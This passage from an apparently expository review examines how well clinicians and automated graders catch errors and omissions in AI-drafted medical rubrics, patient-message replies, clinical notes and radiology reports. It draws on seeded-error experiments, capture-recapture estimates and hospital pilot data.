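For each encounter, two clinicians separately picked the best and worst of three to five notes and wrote a rubric. The team then tested whether each rubric reproduced its author's choice by having a scoring model grade both notes three times. The rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. Some failures may reflect mistakes by the scoring model or early attempts that the author later improved. Even so, experts often wrote criteria that did not work as intended when software applied them, and they would not have discovered this by rereading the text.

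OpenAI's o3 wrote one rubric for each encounter from the same material, and these rubrics did not have to pass the test. To compare the two kinds, the team had each rubric rank the same ten notes and measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of notes in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. Without ties, a tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics put 71% of the pairs in the same order.

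| Versions of the tool | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and the model's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

For the later versions, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's about as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. A clinician's rubric cost about $29.50 and the model's $0.02. But roughly two-thirds of the gap between these two levels of agreement closed because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other. By then most notes were good, with a median score of about 95%, and it is hard to rank ten good notes consistently. Shah and colleagues call this ceiling compression. They attribute the rest of the change to improvement in the model's rubrics, but they describe a single set of 823 rubrics, one for each encounter, and only the notes changed from version to version.

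Shah and colleagues warn that similar rankings don't make the rubrics clinically equivalent, because two rubrics can put notes in the same order while emphasising different things. Some agreement was also built in, since every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on avoiding repetition. If every rubric omits the same important point, their rankings can agree perfectly even though none penalises a note that lacks it. The study supports using cheap model-written rubrics to compare versions of a tool, but it doesn't show that a hospital could do without clinical review of a protocol for treating patients.

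### Why omissions are harder to see

A reviewer can compare a false statement with what they know, but to notice an omission they have to think of the missing item without a prompt from the page. A radiologist who reads "check the liver for fractures" will see the error at once, but may not notice when a list leaves out the liver. Even a reviewer who knows the subject well can fail to recall the missing item during the review. The clinicians in *CLR-voyance* removed many more criteria than they added, which could be because omissions are hard to spot or because the drafts were too long.

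Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested what happens when such gaps remain in a rubric. They had a model insert one error, such as a wrong dose, into each of another model's answers to medical questions and leave the rest unchanged. A grading model then scored both versions with the same rubric. Clinical reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, assessed 117 of the pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

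On all three medical tests the team used, the original and altered answers most often got the same score. HealthBench, an OpenAI test with rubrics written by physicians, was best at telling them apart. Counting ties as half, the original beat the altered answer 59.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with more than 11 in HealthBench, did about as well as guessing.

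Whether a rubric caught an error depended on whether its writer had anticipated it. Rubrics often included a criterion for the right treatment or for sending the patient to hospital in time, and they caught those errors relatively well. They did much worse with doses, numerical cut-offs and unsupported extra diagnoses, because nobody can list every wrong number in advance. A dangerous answer can therefore receive full marks even when every criterion is correct, because a check missing from the reusable rubric leaves false content in an individual case unnoticed.

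Farrow and colleagues tried to catch the errors that the rubrics had missed by adding a criterion for each type of error. This caught 90.6% of the fabricated evidence and 61.8% of the treatment errors, but it only works for errors that somebody has anticipated, and the grader also flagged genuine studies as fabricated. Checking every claim against search results caught many of the missed errors, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. All the graders were language models. A clinician using the same rubric might notice a hundredfold overdose without a criterion for it, but a hospital that uses rubrics to save clinicians' time may not have a clinician reading the answer.

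Omissions cause a different problem when software interprets a filled-in checklist, because an unmentioned finding is as ambiguous there as it is in a radiology report. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, had a vision-language model fill in a checklist of 12 findings from a chest X-ray. A second model, which could not see the image, then used the checklist to decide whether a sentence from a report was supported. They instructed the first model to cover all 12 findings, but before training it left out at least one on 59% of its checklists.

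The team compared eight checking models on sentences such as "no pleural effusion" when the checklist had no entry for effusion. These sentences agreed with labels that software had extracted from the original reports, so the models should presumably have accepted them. One model accepted 1% of them and another accepted 97%. If a checklist doesn't define what a blank means, the result depends on which software reads it.

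Filling every blank with "absent" made seven of the eight models accept at least 97% of these correct sentences, but those seven then also accepted about 90% or more of the sentences that denied a finding the labels recorded as present. When the team instead penalised blanks during training, the model listed all 12 findings every time but did not get detectably better at telling true sentences from false ones. The labels came from reports rather than from radiologists looking at the images, so the study measures agreement with reports, not clinical accuracy. Its results still give reviewers reason to check separately that a checklist is complete and that its instructions distinguish "absent" from "not assessed".

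### How one surviving error repeats

The effect of a missed error depends on how many patients it reaches. Suppose a model drafts a checklist of nine items, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors without introducing any new ones. These figures are made up for illustration, and they assume that errors in different items are unrelated. The chance that an item is still wrong after review is

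0.10 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.04

and the chance that at least one of the nine is wrong is

1 − (1 − 0.04)⁹ = 1 − 0.96⁹ ≈ 0.31

Without review, the chance that a checklist contains an error would be 1 − 0.90⁹, or 61%. The review halves that risk, but almost one checklist in three still goes into use with an error.

Now suppose the hospital uses the checklist for 10,000 scans and the surviving error matters in 5% of them. The error might be a size limit set slightly too high, so that the agent ignores a certain kind of small nodule. It then affects 500 patients, all in the same way.

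Suppose instead that a model drafts 10,000 reports without a shared checklist. Each report covers nine points, a radiologist reviews each report, and the same rates apply, but errors occur separately in every report. The average harm is the same, at 180 cases. With a checklist, an average of 0.36 errors remain after review (9 × 0.04), and each affects 500 patients. With separate reports, there are 90,000 points, and each has a 0.2% chance (0.04 × 0.05) of an error that matters remaining after review.

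But the risk is spread very differently across hospitals. With separate reports, almost every hospital would have between 150 and 210 harmful errors. With a checklist, 69% of hospitals would have none, 26% would have about 500, and 5% would have two or more errors in the list and could have 1,000 or more affected patients. If a hospital adopts a checklist and sees no problems, the checklist may be good, or staff may not have noticed its errors yet.

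Repeating an error across many patients also makes it easier to find and fix. If an error matters in 5% of scans, a random sample of 100 scans has a 99% chance of including at least one affected patient. An auditor who recognises the problem can fix it for all later patients by editing one line. If the reports were instead drafted separately, a sample of 100 would contain about two harmful errors on average, and correcting them would not fix any errors in the other 9,900 reports. This advantage depends on the auditor recognising the error, which is least likely with an omission, because the item is missing from every report and the affected patients' reports look like all the others.

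The workload differs even more, since the checklist has nine items to read and the reports contain 90,000 statements. One sensible use of the time saved is to have a second person review the checklist.

### What a second reviewer adds

If a second reviewer also catches 60% of errors, independently of the first, the chance that an item stays wrong falls to 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.016. The benefit is smaller if both reviewers tend to miss the same things. The table continues the example and includes a case where the second reviewer catches only 30% of the errors the first one missed.

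| Review | Chance that an item stays wrong | Chance of at least one error in the list | Average number of patients affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 61% | 450 |
| One reviewer | 4% | 31% | 180 |
| Two, partly dependent | 2.8% | 23% | 126 |
| Two, independent | 1.6% | 14% | 72 |

If the second reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the first, the second review loses half of its benefit. If the second reviewer misses everything the first one missed, the risk stays at 31%. The hospital can still record that two clinicians approved the checklist, which may give staff more confidence in it than it deserves.

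A second reviewer who can see that a respected colleague has already corrected the list may read it less critically. Chandak and colleagues prevented this by hiding the first physician's changes and decision from the second. The first physician could approve, edit or reject a draft, and the second could only approve or reject the resulting version. The team gives one total for all rejections, so readers can't tell how many faults the second physician found.

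Blinded reviewers may still make the same errors because they had similar training or read the same draft. Two radiologists who learned from the same textbook may accept the same outdated threshold, and both may overlook an item that the draft omits. A reviewer from another specialty or hospital may catch the threshold. For omissions, a more promising approach is to have someone write a list without seeing the draft and then compare the two. Reviewers may also be less independent if they helped produce the material. The eight physicians who relabelled the values in the dilemmas couldn't see the original labels, but they had helped to write or approve the cases. They might have agreed even less with the original labels if they had been new to the material.

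The results from *JHealthBench-L* suggest that a second independent reader can find many problems the first missed. The two physicians in the final stage gave the same verdict on 93.7% of the criteria and both approved 93.6%, so they can have flagged only about one criterion in common. On average, either physician alone would have raised about half of the flags. Some flags concerned structure or wording, so not all of them point to real errors. Still, because the two physicians flagged almost entirely different criteria, a third would probably find more problems.

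The rule for combining verdicts matters as well. *MedDialogRubrics* had three experts but deleted a criterion only if at least two of them voted against it. Suppose each expert independently votes to delete 60% of wrong criteria. The majority then removes

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

or 65% of them, barely more than one expert working alone. If a single objection were enough, the three would remove 94%. The price of that stricter rule is a larger number of false objections. If each expert also objects to 10% of the correct criteria, a majority vote deletes about 3% of these and the single-objection rule 27%. A hospital can avoid most of that loss by treating an objection as a reason to discuss the item instead of deleting it, which is affordable for a list of nine items.

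## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors, with results from patient messages

The calculations for the nine-item checklist assumed that a reviewer catches 60% of the errors. Researchers have to measure the real figure by experiment, and so far they have mostly used case-level drafts. In the most direct experiment on patient messages, 20 doctors caught about a third of the errors.

The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Researchers can measure it by planting errors or estimate it by comparing what two reviewers find.

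### Seeded errors

A seeded error is one that a researcher puts into a draft on purpose. It can be false content, such as a dose changed from 5 mg to 50 mg, or an omission, such as deleting the sentence that tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. Reviewers then edit a mixture of altered and correct drafts as they would at work, and the researcher counts how many seeded errors remain in the final versions.

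Researchers have to decide before the study what counts as a correction. A doctor who deletes "this is probably indigestion" from a reply about chest pain removes a false reassurance, but the patient still doesn't learn that they need an ambulance.

A detection rate means little without a count of false alarms, which are correct statements that a reviewer treats as wrong. Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 statements, 10 of them wrong. One reviewer corrects eight of the errors and changes two of the 90 correct statements. Another corrects nine errors but changes 45 correct statements. The second reviewer has the higher detection rate, 90% against 80%, but has altered half of the correct statements, and every needless change takes time and can introduce a new mistake.

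Taking part in an experiment may also change how carefully doctors read. They may read more carefully than usual because they know a researcher will inspect their edits, or less carefully because a mistake can't hurt anyone. Researchers can reduce the first effect by presenting the study as a test of the drafting tool and revealing the planted errors afterwards.

Errors are usually more frequent in these experiments than in practice. In an early study of GPT-4 that Mass General Brigham announced in 2024, 58% of the drafted replies were acceptable without editing and 7% were unsafe if left unedited. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study used 100 invented messages from cancer patients. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the 7% is a historical figure, but at that rate a doctor who reviews 18 drafts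 would see about one unsafe draft.

To measure a detection rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 96 independent chances for a reviewer to catch an error (0.25 × 1.96² / 0.10²). That takes about 1,370 reviews if 7% of drafts contain errors, or about 430 if four in 18 do. But the higher error rate may also change the detection rate, because reviewers who meet an error in about one draft in five may stay more alert than those who meet one in fourteen.

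Planted errors are also limited to those a researcher thinks of. A tenfold overdose is easy to think of, and a doctor can easily spot it. A model's actual mistakes may be less dramatic and harder to notice.

### Capture-recapture

Using two reviewers makes it possible to estimate how many errors occur naturally, without planting any. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later checks how many fish in a second catch carry the mark.

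Suppose reviewer A finds 6 errors in a draft and reviewer B, working separately, finds 5, of which 3 are also on A's list. B found 3 of A's 6 errors, so B seems to catch about half of what is there. If B's 5 errors are half of the total, the draft contains about 10:

estimated total = (errors A found × errors B found) / errors both found = (6 × 5) / 3 = 10

Together they found 8 different errors (6 + 5 − 3), so about 2 remain that both missed.

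A single draft gives a very rough estimate. If the reviewers had shared 2 errors instead of 3, the estimated total would be 15, with 6 still undiscovered. If they had shared 4, it would be 7.5, with almost none undiscovered. Researchers therefore need to pool many drafts before the estimate is useful.

The formula also assumes that finding an error doesn't make the other reviewer more or less likely to find it. Reviewers with shared blind spots break this assumption. Imagine 20 errors, of which 10 are plain and 10 subtle. Each reviewer catches 80% of the plain ones and 10% of the subtle ones, so each finds 9 on average. They share about 6.5, nearly all of them plain. The formula then gives

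(9 × 9) / 6.5 ≈ 12.5

when the true total is 20. The two reviewers have found about 11.5 different errors between them, so the calculation suggests that one is left, when there are really eight or nine. The subtle errors hardly enter the calculation because hardly anyone finds them. An omission that both reviewers' training has taught them to overlook will not enter it at all.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on doses and the other on tone, they'll find few of the same errors even when both are thorough.

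Seeding a draft with known errors allows a similar estimate with one reviewer. If the reviewer catches 6 of 10 planted errors and 3 natural ones, the draft probably contained about 5 natural errors (3 / 0.6). This assumes the planted errors were as hard to find as the natural ones.

### Twenty doctors and four wrong drafts

Biro and colleagues published the experiment on patient messages in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area and gave each 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and "send" in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. In a third, the model missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic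 advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors. On average, a doctor missed 66.6% of the wrong drafts, and one doctor addressed all four errors. Afterwards, 18 doctors said the drafts were trustworthy and 15 said they were safe to use.

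These figures have wide margins of uncertainty because they come from 20 people. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples.

| Result | Doctors | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed an error (lowest figure for any of the four) | 13 of 20 | 65% | 43% to 82% |
| Flagged the advice on the sick child | 5 of 20 | 25% | 11% to 47% |
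| Sent a wrong draft unedited (lowest figure) | 7 of 20 | 35% | 18% to 57% |
| Sent a wrong draft unedited (highest figure) | 9 of 20 | 45% | 26% to 66% |
| Dealt with all four errors | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% |
| Thought the drafts safe to use | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |

Even at the favourable end of the first interval, more than four in ten doctors would miss the error. The study is therefore large enough to rule out near-perfect detection under its conditions, but too small to distinguish a miss rate of one half from one of three-quarters. The intervals also account only for which doctors were sampled, not which errors were chosen. Because the study used only four errors, its results don't show how the same doctors would have done on a wrong dose or a message meant for another patient.

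The counts also show that an edit is weak evidence that a doctor caught the error. For each wrong draft, at least 13 doctors missed the error and at most nine sent the text unchanged, so at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated any edit as a sign of careful review would have misjudged these doctors.

The doctors' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had caught the errors. Nineteen of them sent at least one message containing an error, and 15 thought the drafts were safe, so at least 14 did both.

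### Used and discarded drafts

In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used hospital records to study 1,570 draft replies to real patients at Stanford Health Care, written between October 2024 and January 2025. Clinicians used 132 drafts and discarded 1,438. A language model checked every draft for 59 types of error, comparing it with up to five earlier replies to similar messages. The model counted 36 errors in the used drafts (0.27 per draft) and 989 in the discarded ones (0.69 per draft).

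Clinicians evidently preferred the better drafts. They discarded 92% of all drafts, and these contained 96% of the errors that the checker had counted (989 of 1,025). Discarding the same number at random would have removed about 92% of the errors, so the 96% figure alone doesn't show that clinicians were good at detecting errors. They may also have rejected many drafts for reasons unrelated to errors, such as length. The checker assessed the drafts before any editing, so clinicians may have corrected some of the remaining 36 errors before sending the replies.

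The differences between types of error are more suggestive. Incomplete answers, wrong names in the greeting and data from the wrong patient were less common in the used drafts. A few subtler problems were slightly more common, including failure to escalate care (by 1.1 percentage points), departures from a clinical guideline (0.9 points) and missing advice on what to do if things get worse (0.4 points). Chen and colleagues had expected this pattern, because missing advice is harder to notice than a wrong name. But the evidence is weak. One draft is 0.76% of 132, so the largest of these differences amounts to one or two drafts.

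All of these counts depend on the automated checker. To test it, a physician independently reviewed 100 of the drafts, about half of which the checker had flagged. The team also ran a simpler version of the checker that was not given the earlier replies.

| | Simpler checker | Checker with earlier replies | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with at least one error | 43 | 36 | 57 |
| Drafts with a clinical reasoning error | 43 | 36 | 54 |
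| Drafts with a communication error | 37 | 32 | 16 |

The better checker flagged 36 drafts, so it must have passed at least 21 of the 57 in which the physician found an error. It found 58% of the individual errors that the physician labelled, and 44% of its labels matched the physician's. It was too strict about wording and often missed departures from the clinic's procedures, many of which are unwritten. Because it under-reported errors of clinical reasoning, the drafts that were used probably contained more of them than the figure of 0.27 suggests. Only one physician reviewed the drafts, and a second might have found errors that the first missed.

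The 57% is not an estimate for all drafts, because the sample deliberately included more flagged drafts than usual.

### Why so few drafts go out

Staff at a large New York health system discarded most drafts, as Stanford's clinicians did. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, a 2025 analysis of the health system's audit logs, followed 75 staff members from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. Better prompts raised the share from 12% to 20%. The AI drafted a reply to every incoming message, although 80% of the messages never received a reply, so staff had many unneeded drafts to look at.

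Hu and colleagues' review of 23 studies lists similar figures from other live pilots. Clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts in one pilot, 20% of 9,621 in another and 17.5% in a third. Use rose to 35.8% in a follow-up to the third pilot that added nurses. In another pilot, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying.

Low use limits the harm that bad drafts can do, but it is weak evidence that clinicians catch errors, because a doctor may write "Yes, come in on Thursday" without opening the four-paragraph draft. As hospitals improve their prompts and staff use more of the drafts, hospitals will rely more on reviewers to catch errors. These pilots did not measure how often reviewers do so.

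### What doctors change

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, compared ways of reviewing a draft. Nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another directly edited a GPT-4o draft, and a third told the model what to change. Two other doctors then rated each answer without knowing how their colleague had produced it.

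| Way of working | Answers changed | Average time per answer | Average time per changed answer | Harmful ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | – | 52.0 s | – | 14 |
| Editing the draft | 34 of 144 | 27.9 s | 50.2 s | 7 |
| Instructing the model | 51 of 144 | 46.4 s | 85.3 s | 5 |

When the doctors could edit the drafts directly, they left more than three-quarters of them unchanged. All of the time saved came from those drafts, because answers the doctors edited took about as long as answers written from scratch. Judging by the averages, the doctors spent roughly 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged. The drafts were about 350 characters long, so 21 seconds is enough to read one through but not to look anything up.

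In interviews, some reviewers said they had left an answer unchanged if it was "not completely wrong". One draft included advice that patients could wash their hair after a week. The reviewing doctor normally advises two weeks but did not change it. This is a missed error if the standard is the doctor's own advice, but not if the standard is what a reasonable surgeon might say.

The doctors corrected some plain mistakes. One draft wrongly said that surgeons don't use needles in cataract surgery, and another told patients to fast for six hours, as for a general anaesthetic, when two hours is enough for the local anaesthetic they would have. But of the 142 edits the team classified, only 27 corrected wrong or ambiguous content, while 63 removed superfluous detail. Instructing the model to make edits also carried a small risk, because in five cases it carried out the instruction wrongly, for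 instance by deleting the second sentence when asked to remove the third. Coloured highlighting of the changes helped the doctors notice these errors.

The study has no detection rate because nobody listed the errors in the drafts beforehand. Unlike the message experiment, it compared drafted answers with answers written from scratch. The colleagues rated the drafted answers, which were much longer, as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm. A hospital deciding whether to use drafts needs both a detection rate and this comparison, because doctors also make errors when they write answers themselves.

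The hair-washing example raises the question of how far doctors agree on the right reply. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and a rural health system connected with Dartmouth College. They used nearly all of them to train models and kept 2,000 to build test sets. Their software compared each AI draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence. It counted what the clinician would have had to delete and add to turn the draft into that reply, and combined the two counts in an F1 score.

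The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing what clinicians' replies usually contain, scored 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. The score is based on how much of the draft's content matched the clinician's reply (about 20%) and how much of what the clinician wanted to say the draft covered (about 43%). At those rates, the clinician would still have deleted most of the draft and written more than half of the reply.

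When the team treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was 0.24. Clinicians would have to edit each other's replies about as heavily as the model's, so the forecast is a poor measure of errors.

The analysis is more useful for finding omissions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special training or prompting did so in 2%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer could easily approve the draft because nothing in it is false.

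No clinician reviewed the study's AI drafts for a live patient. Seegmiller and colleagues explain that their hospital network does not allow their models to be used on live messages, so the study estimates how much editing the drafts would need without observing any. Dartmouth, however, presents the work as a study of a portal that uses AI drafts, and its wording suggests that the physician replaced an AI draft.

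### Visit notes and discharge summaries

Doctors have an advantage when they review AI-written visit notes rather than replies to messages, because they were present at the visit. In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians checked 356 drafts of their own notes, usually on the day of the visit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports accidental omissions in 18% of these drafts, invented content in 11.5% and wrongly included material in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the physician judged that an error would pose a serious or imminent risk if nobody corrected it. One of these errors was an invented instruction to take aspirin for ankle pain.

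Physicians found these errors when prompted by a form to look for them. In a separate count of 960 notes from ordinary use, physicians left 143 (14.9%) unedited. If they had chosen those notes without regard to quality, about eight would have contained a serious error (5.3% of 143). The real number is probably lower, since a good draft needs less editing. Some physicians changed 2% of the words on average and others more than two-thirds, a wider range than differences in draft quality are likely to explain.

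Many edits to visit notes add information the model was not given. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed 30,000 notes from a commercial drafting tool made by Abridge, where several of them work. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change with no support in the model's input, such as a test result that arrived later. These edits raise the edit rate even when the model made no mistake.

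Discharge summaries are harder on the reviewer, who may have to condense a week of notes by several colleagues. Small, Austrian and colleagues tested review under time pressure in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025). Ten resident physicians had ten minutes to read each patient's record, then three minutes to improve each of two accounts of the hospital stay, one written by a model and one by the patient's own doctors. Without knowing which was which, the residents changed an average of 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the doctors'.

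Senior physicians then compared the edited versions in 200 evaluations. They found more false content in the model's version in 52, more in the doctors' version in 19, and no difference in 129. They usually called the difference slight, and they rated the model's versions as more complete. The residents had edited the model's text less. Nobody counted the errors before editing, so it is unclear whether the residents missed more errors in the model's text or it had more to begin with. The tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and worked from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. The hospital has since helped the vendor add links from each fact to its source.

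*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a rare case in which several doctors reviewed the same naturally occurring error. An audit of 50 drafts found invented content in one, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the passage, and the least experienced left it in. The detection rate was much higher than in the message experiment, but with one error and six doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%.

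The same audit found six omissions. To see whether the omissions mattered, the researchers looked at notes that six doctors had written by hand for the same patients. Of these 36 notes, 21 left out the same item as the model. The researchers infer that the missing items were unimportant. They may be right, but doctors who tend to overlook the same important items would produce the same result.

By 2025, some hospitals were testing AI-generated summaries good enough that a reviewer might be tempted to stop checking them. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a study at a Dutch academic hospital in which eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries, one written by AI and one by a physician, without knowing which was which. They found the AI versions about as correct as the physicians' and more concise, but less complete. Both reviewers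 trusted the AI version in 85.3% of cases and the physician's in 95.5%, and they rejected nine AI versions outright. At that rate, a doctor who reviewed such summaries every day would have to catch about three unacceptable ones in every hundred.

### Do simulations understate care in practice?

Clinicians may reasonably object to having their care judged by a simulation. A family doctor who knew that diabetes ran in a child's family might have recognised the ketoacidosis at once. Doctors also have a reason to open the record or telephone when the patient is real. In practice they can ignore a draft, whereas the experiment gave each participant 18 drafts to edit and send.

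Live data partly support this objection. In the pilot where clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts, Hu and colleagues report that only 2.6% went out with little or no editing. Even if the 2.6% is a share of all drafts, it is at most about 15% of those clinicians used. In the simulation, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent each wrong draft unedited. Doctors at work therefore seem less willing to send a draft unedited than those in the simulation, although the two figures come from different tools and only the simulation figure concerns drafts known to be wrong.

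Other differences suggest that doctors may catch fewer errors in practice than in the simulation. The doctors in the simulation knew they were taking part in a study, and they met errors in 22% of the drafts, more than three times the rate of unsafe drafts in the Mass General Brigham study. Both conditions should have made them more alert. A doctor clearing an inbox between appointments has less time, more interruptions and long runs of drafts with nothing wrong. The live data also concern editing, which does not always correct errors. In the experiment, several doctors edited a draft without removing its error.

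The number of unsafe replies that reach patients depends heavily on which effect is stronger. Suppose clinicians use 2,000 of 10,000 drafted replies, and 7% of those 2,000 are unsafe as drafted. If clinicians catch a third of the 140 unsafe replies, about 93 reach patients. If they catch 90%, 14 do. Both totals may be too high, because the 7% figure is old and clinicians tend to pick the better drafts, but the ratio would stay the same. A hospital has no good reason to assume the lower number without measuring its own detection rate.

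Stanford already has the data for such a measurement. For each exchange, Chen and colleagues extracted the patient's message, the AI draft and the reply the clinician sent. Physicians could mark the errors in each of the 132 drafts that clinicians used and check whether the sent reply still contains them. This would give a detection rate for real patient messages without planting any errors. If two physicians marked the drafts separately, capture-recapture would give a rough estimate of how many errors both had missed.

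## Whether radiologists catch errors in drafted reports

Unlike the doctors in the message experiment, radiologists who review a drafted report can compare every sentence with the scan. There is little evidence on how well they do this, because most experiments with errors in reports give readers no images, and the studies that provide images have mostly judged the finished reports without tracing which errors came from the draft.

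### Twenty chest CTs with simulated drafts

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a small experiment with scans from CT-RATE, the collection Roschewitz and colleagues later used to test RadAgent. One board-certified radiologist and two residents (doctors training in radiology) each wrote reports on 20 chest CTs, ten by editing a template that describes a normal chest and ten by editing a draft report.

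GPT-4 wrote the drafts by inserting findings from the original reports into the normal template, and no model analyzed the scans. In half the cases, GPT-4 also added one to three errors, such as an invented or omitted finding.

With drafts, the median time per report fell 24%, from 573 to 435 seconds. One reader's median nearly halved, from 678 to 356 seconds, but another's fell only from 904 to 879, and that reader's average time rose. An experienced radiologist then checked all the signed reports and found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts and 0.38 with the template.

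Those averages correspond to about 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 errors in 29 (the team lost one report to a recording fault). Treated as simple counts, they give a ratio of 0.70 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 1.75, so the drafts may have cut significant errors by more than two-thirds or raised them by three-quarters. Acosta and colleagues call for larger studies, but their conclusion that drafts save time without compromising accuracy is stronger than these counts support. Four of the seven researchers work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which makes drafting software.

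The experiment produced no detection rate. The team could have calculated one by checking which planted errors remained in the signed reports, but it reported only the total number of significant errors from any source. That total would exclude any remaining planted error that the judge considered trivial.

The comparison group also had to correct errors, because its drafts were templates of normal findings. If a patient has fluid around the lungs, the template's "no pleural effusion" is false, and the radiologist has to notice the fluid and replace the sentence. The study therefore compares two kinds of draft, one of which is wrong in a predictable way.

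The reporting software highlighted every abnormal statement in the AI drafts, whether correct or not, which drew the reader's attention to invented findings. When a draft left out a nodule, the reader saw only an unhighlighted sentence about normal lungs and had to find the nodule on the scan.

### Drafts in live use

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied drafts that a model wrote from real images during routine care. From November 2023 to April 2024, some radiologists at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system, could load a draft into their reporting software and edit it. The team compared 11,980 radiographs (ordinary X-ray images) that these radiologists reported using drafts with an equal number that they had reported just before they began using drafts.

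The average time fell from 189 to 160 seconds (15.5%) for radiologists with access to drafts. Colleagues without access showed no change over the same period, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the drop. But the drafts were not assigned at random, and radiologists may have chosen them more often for straightforward images. Radiologists edited the drafts substantially, and the median amount of changed text was 31% of the draft's length for chest images and 63% for other parts of the body.

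Radiologists rated the quality of 800 finished reports, half of them written with a draft. They did not know which reports these were or who had signed each report. Clinical ratings, on a scale from 1 (disagreement with most of the report) to 4 (all findings appropriately reported), did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Peer review of this kind can reveal that a report omits a visible fracture or puts a finding on the wrong side. Because the raters were blinded, their opinion of AI could not influence the scores, but they saw only the final reports. A radiologist who removes five errors from a bad draft and one who signs a perfect draft unread can both receive a 4, so the ratings cannot show how many draft errors the radiologists caught.

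Peer review also depends on what the raters can see, and they may miss the same faint abnormality that the signing radiologist missed. The raters agreed unanimously on 61.4% of the reports, which Huang and colleagues describe as fair agreement.

The peer review could also miss an increase in rare but serious errors. If 1% of reports written without drafts contained a dangerous error and drafts doubled that to 2%, the review would be expected to include four such reports without drafts and eight with them. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. Across the 11,980 reports in live use, the same doubling would mean about 120 more reports with a dangerous error.

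The sample was larger for addenda, the corrections that radiologists append to signed reports. Radiologists wrote 16 addenda before the drafts and 17 with them. An addendum is written only if someone finds the error after the report is signed, so the near-identical counts are reassuring only about errors that were found.

In a separate part of the study, the team used the model's draft texts to search 97,651 radiographs for unexpected pneumothorax (air around the lung) that needed urgent attention. The radiologists' final reports identified 33 such cases, and the search found 24 of them. In nearly all of the other nine, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft reported no significant one. Because the final reports were the reference, any case missed by both the draft and the radiologist would not have been counted.

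Those nine radiologists reported a pneumothorax that the draft had missed, but they may not have been correcting the drafts. Only some radiologists had access to drafts, and the study does not report whether these nine had opened them. The 33 cases also exclude any in which a radiologist accepted a draft's false denial, because the final report would then have contained no pneumothorax.

### Hunting for errors with the answer alongside

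*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, used to test software for scoring reports, in which radiologists only had to find errors. A language model rewrote each of 100 chest or abdominal CT reports in three versions and planted up to seven errors in each version. Two radiologists from a group of four, all board-certified, independently read each version. They did not know which errors the model had planted, but they could compare each version with the original, correct report, so they did not need the scan.

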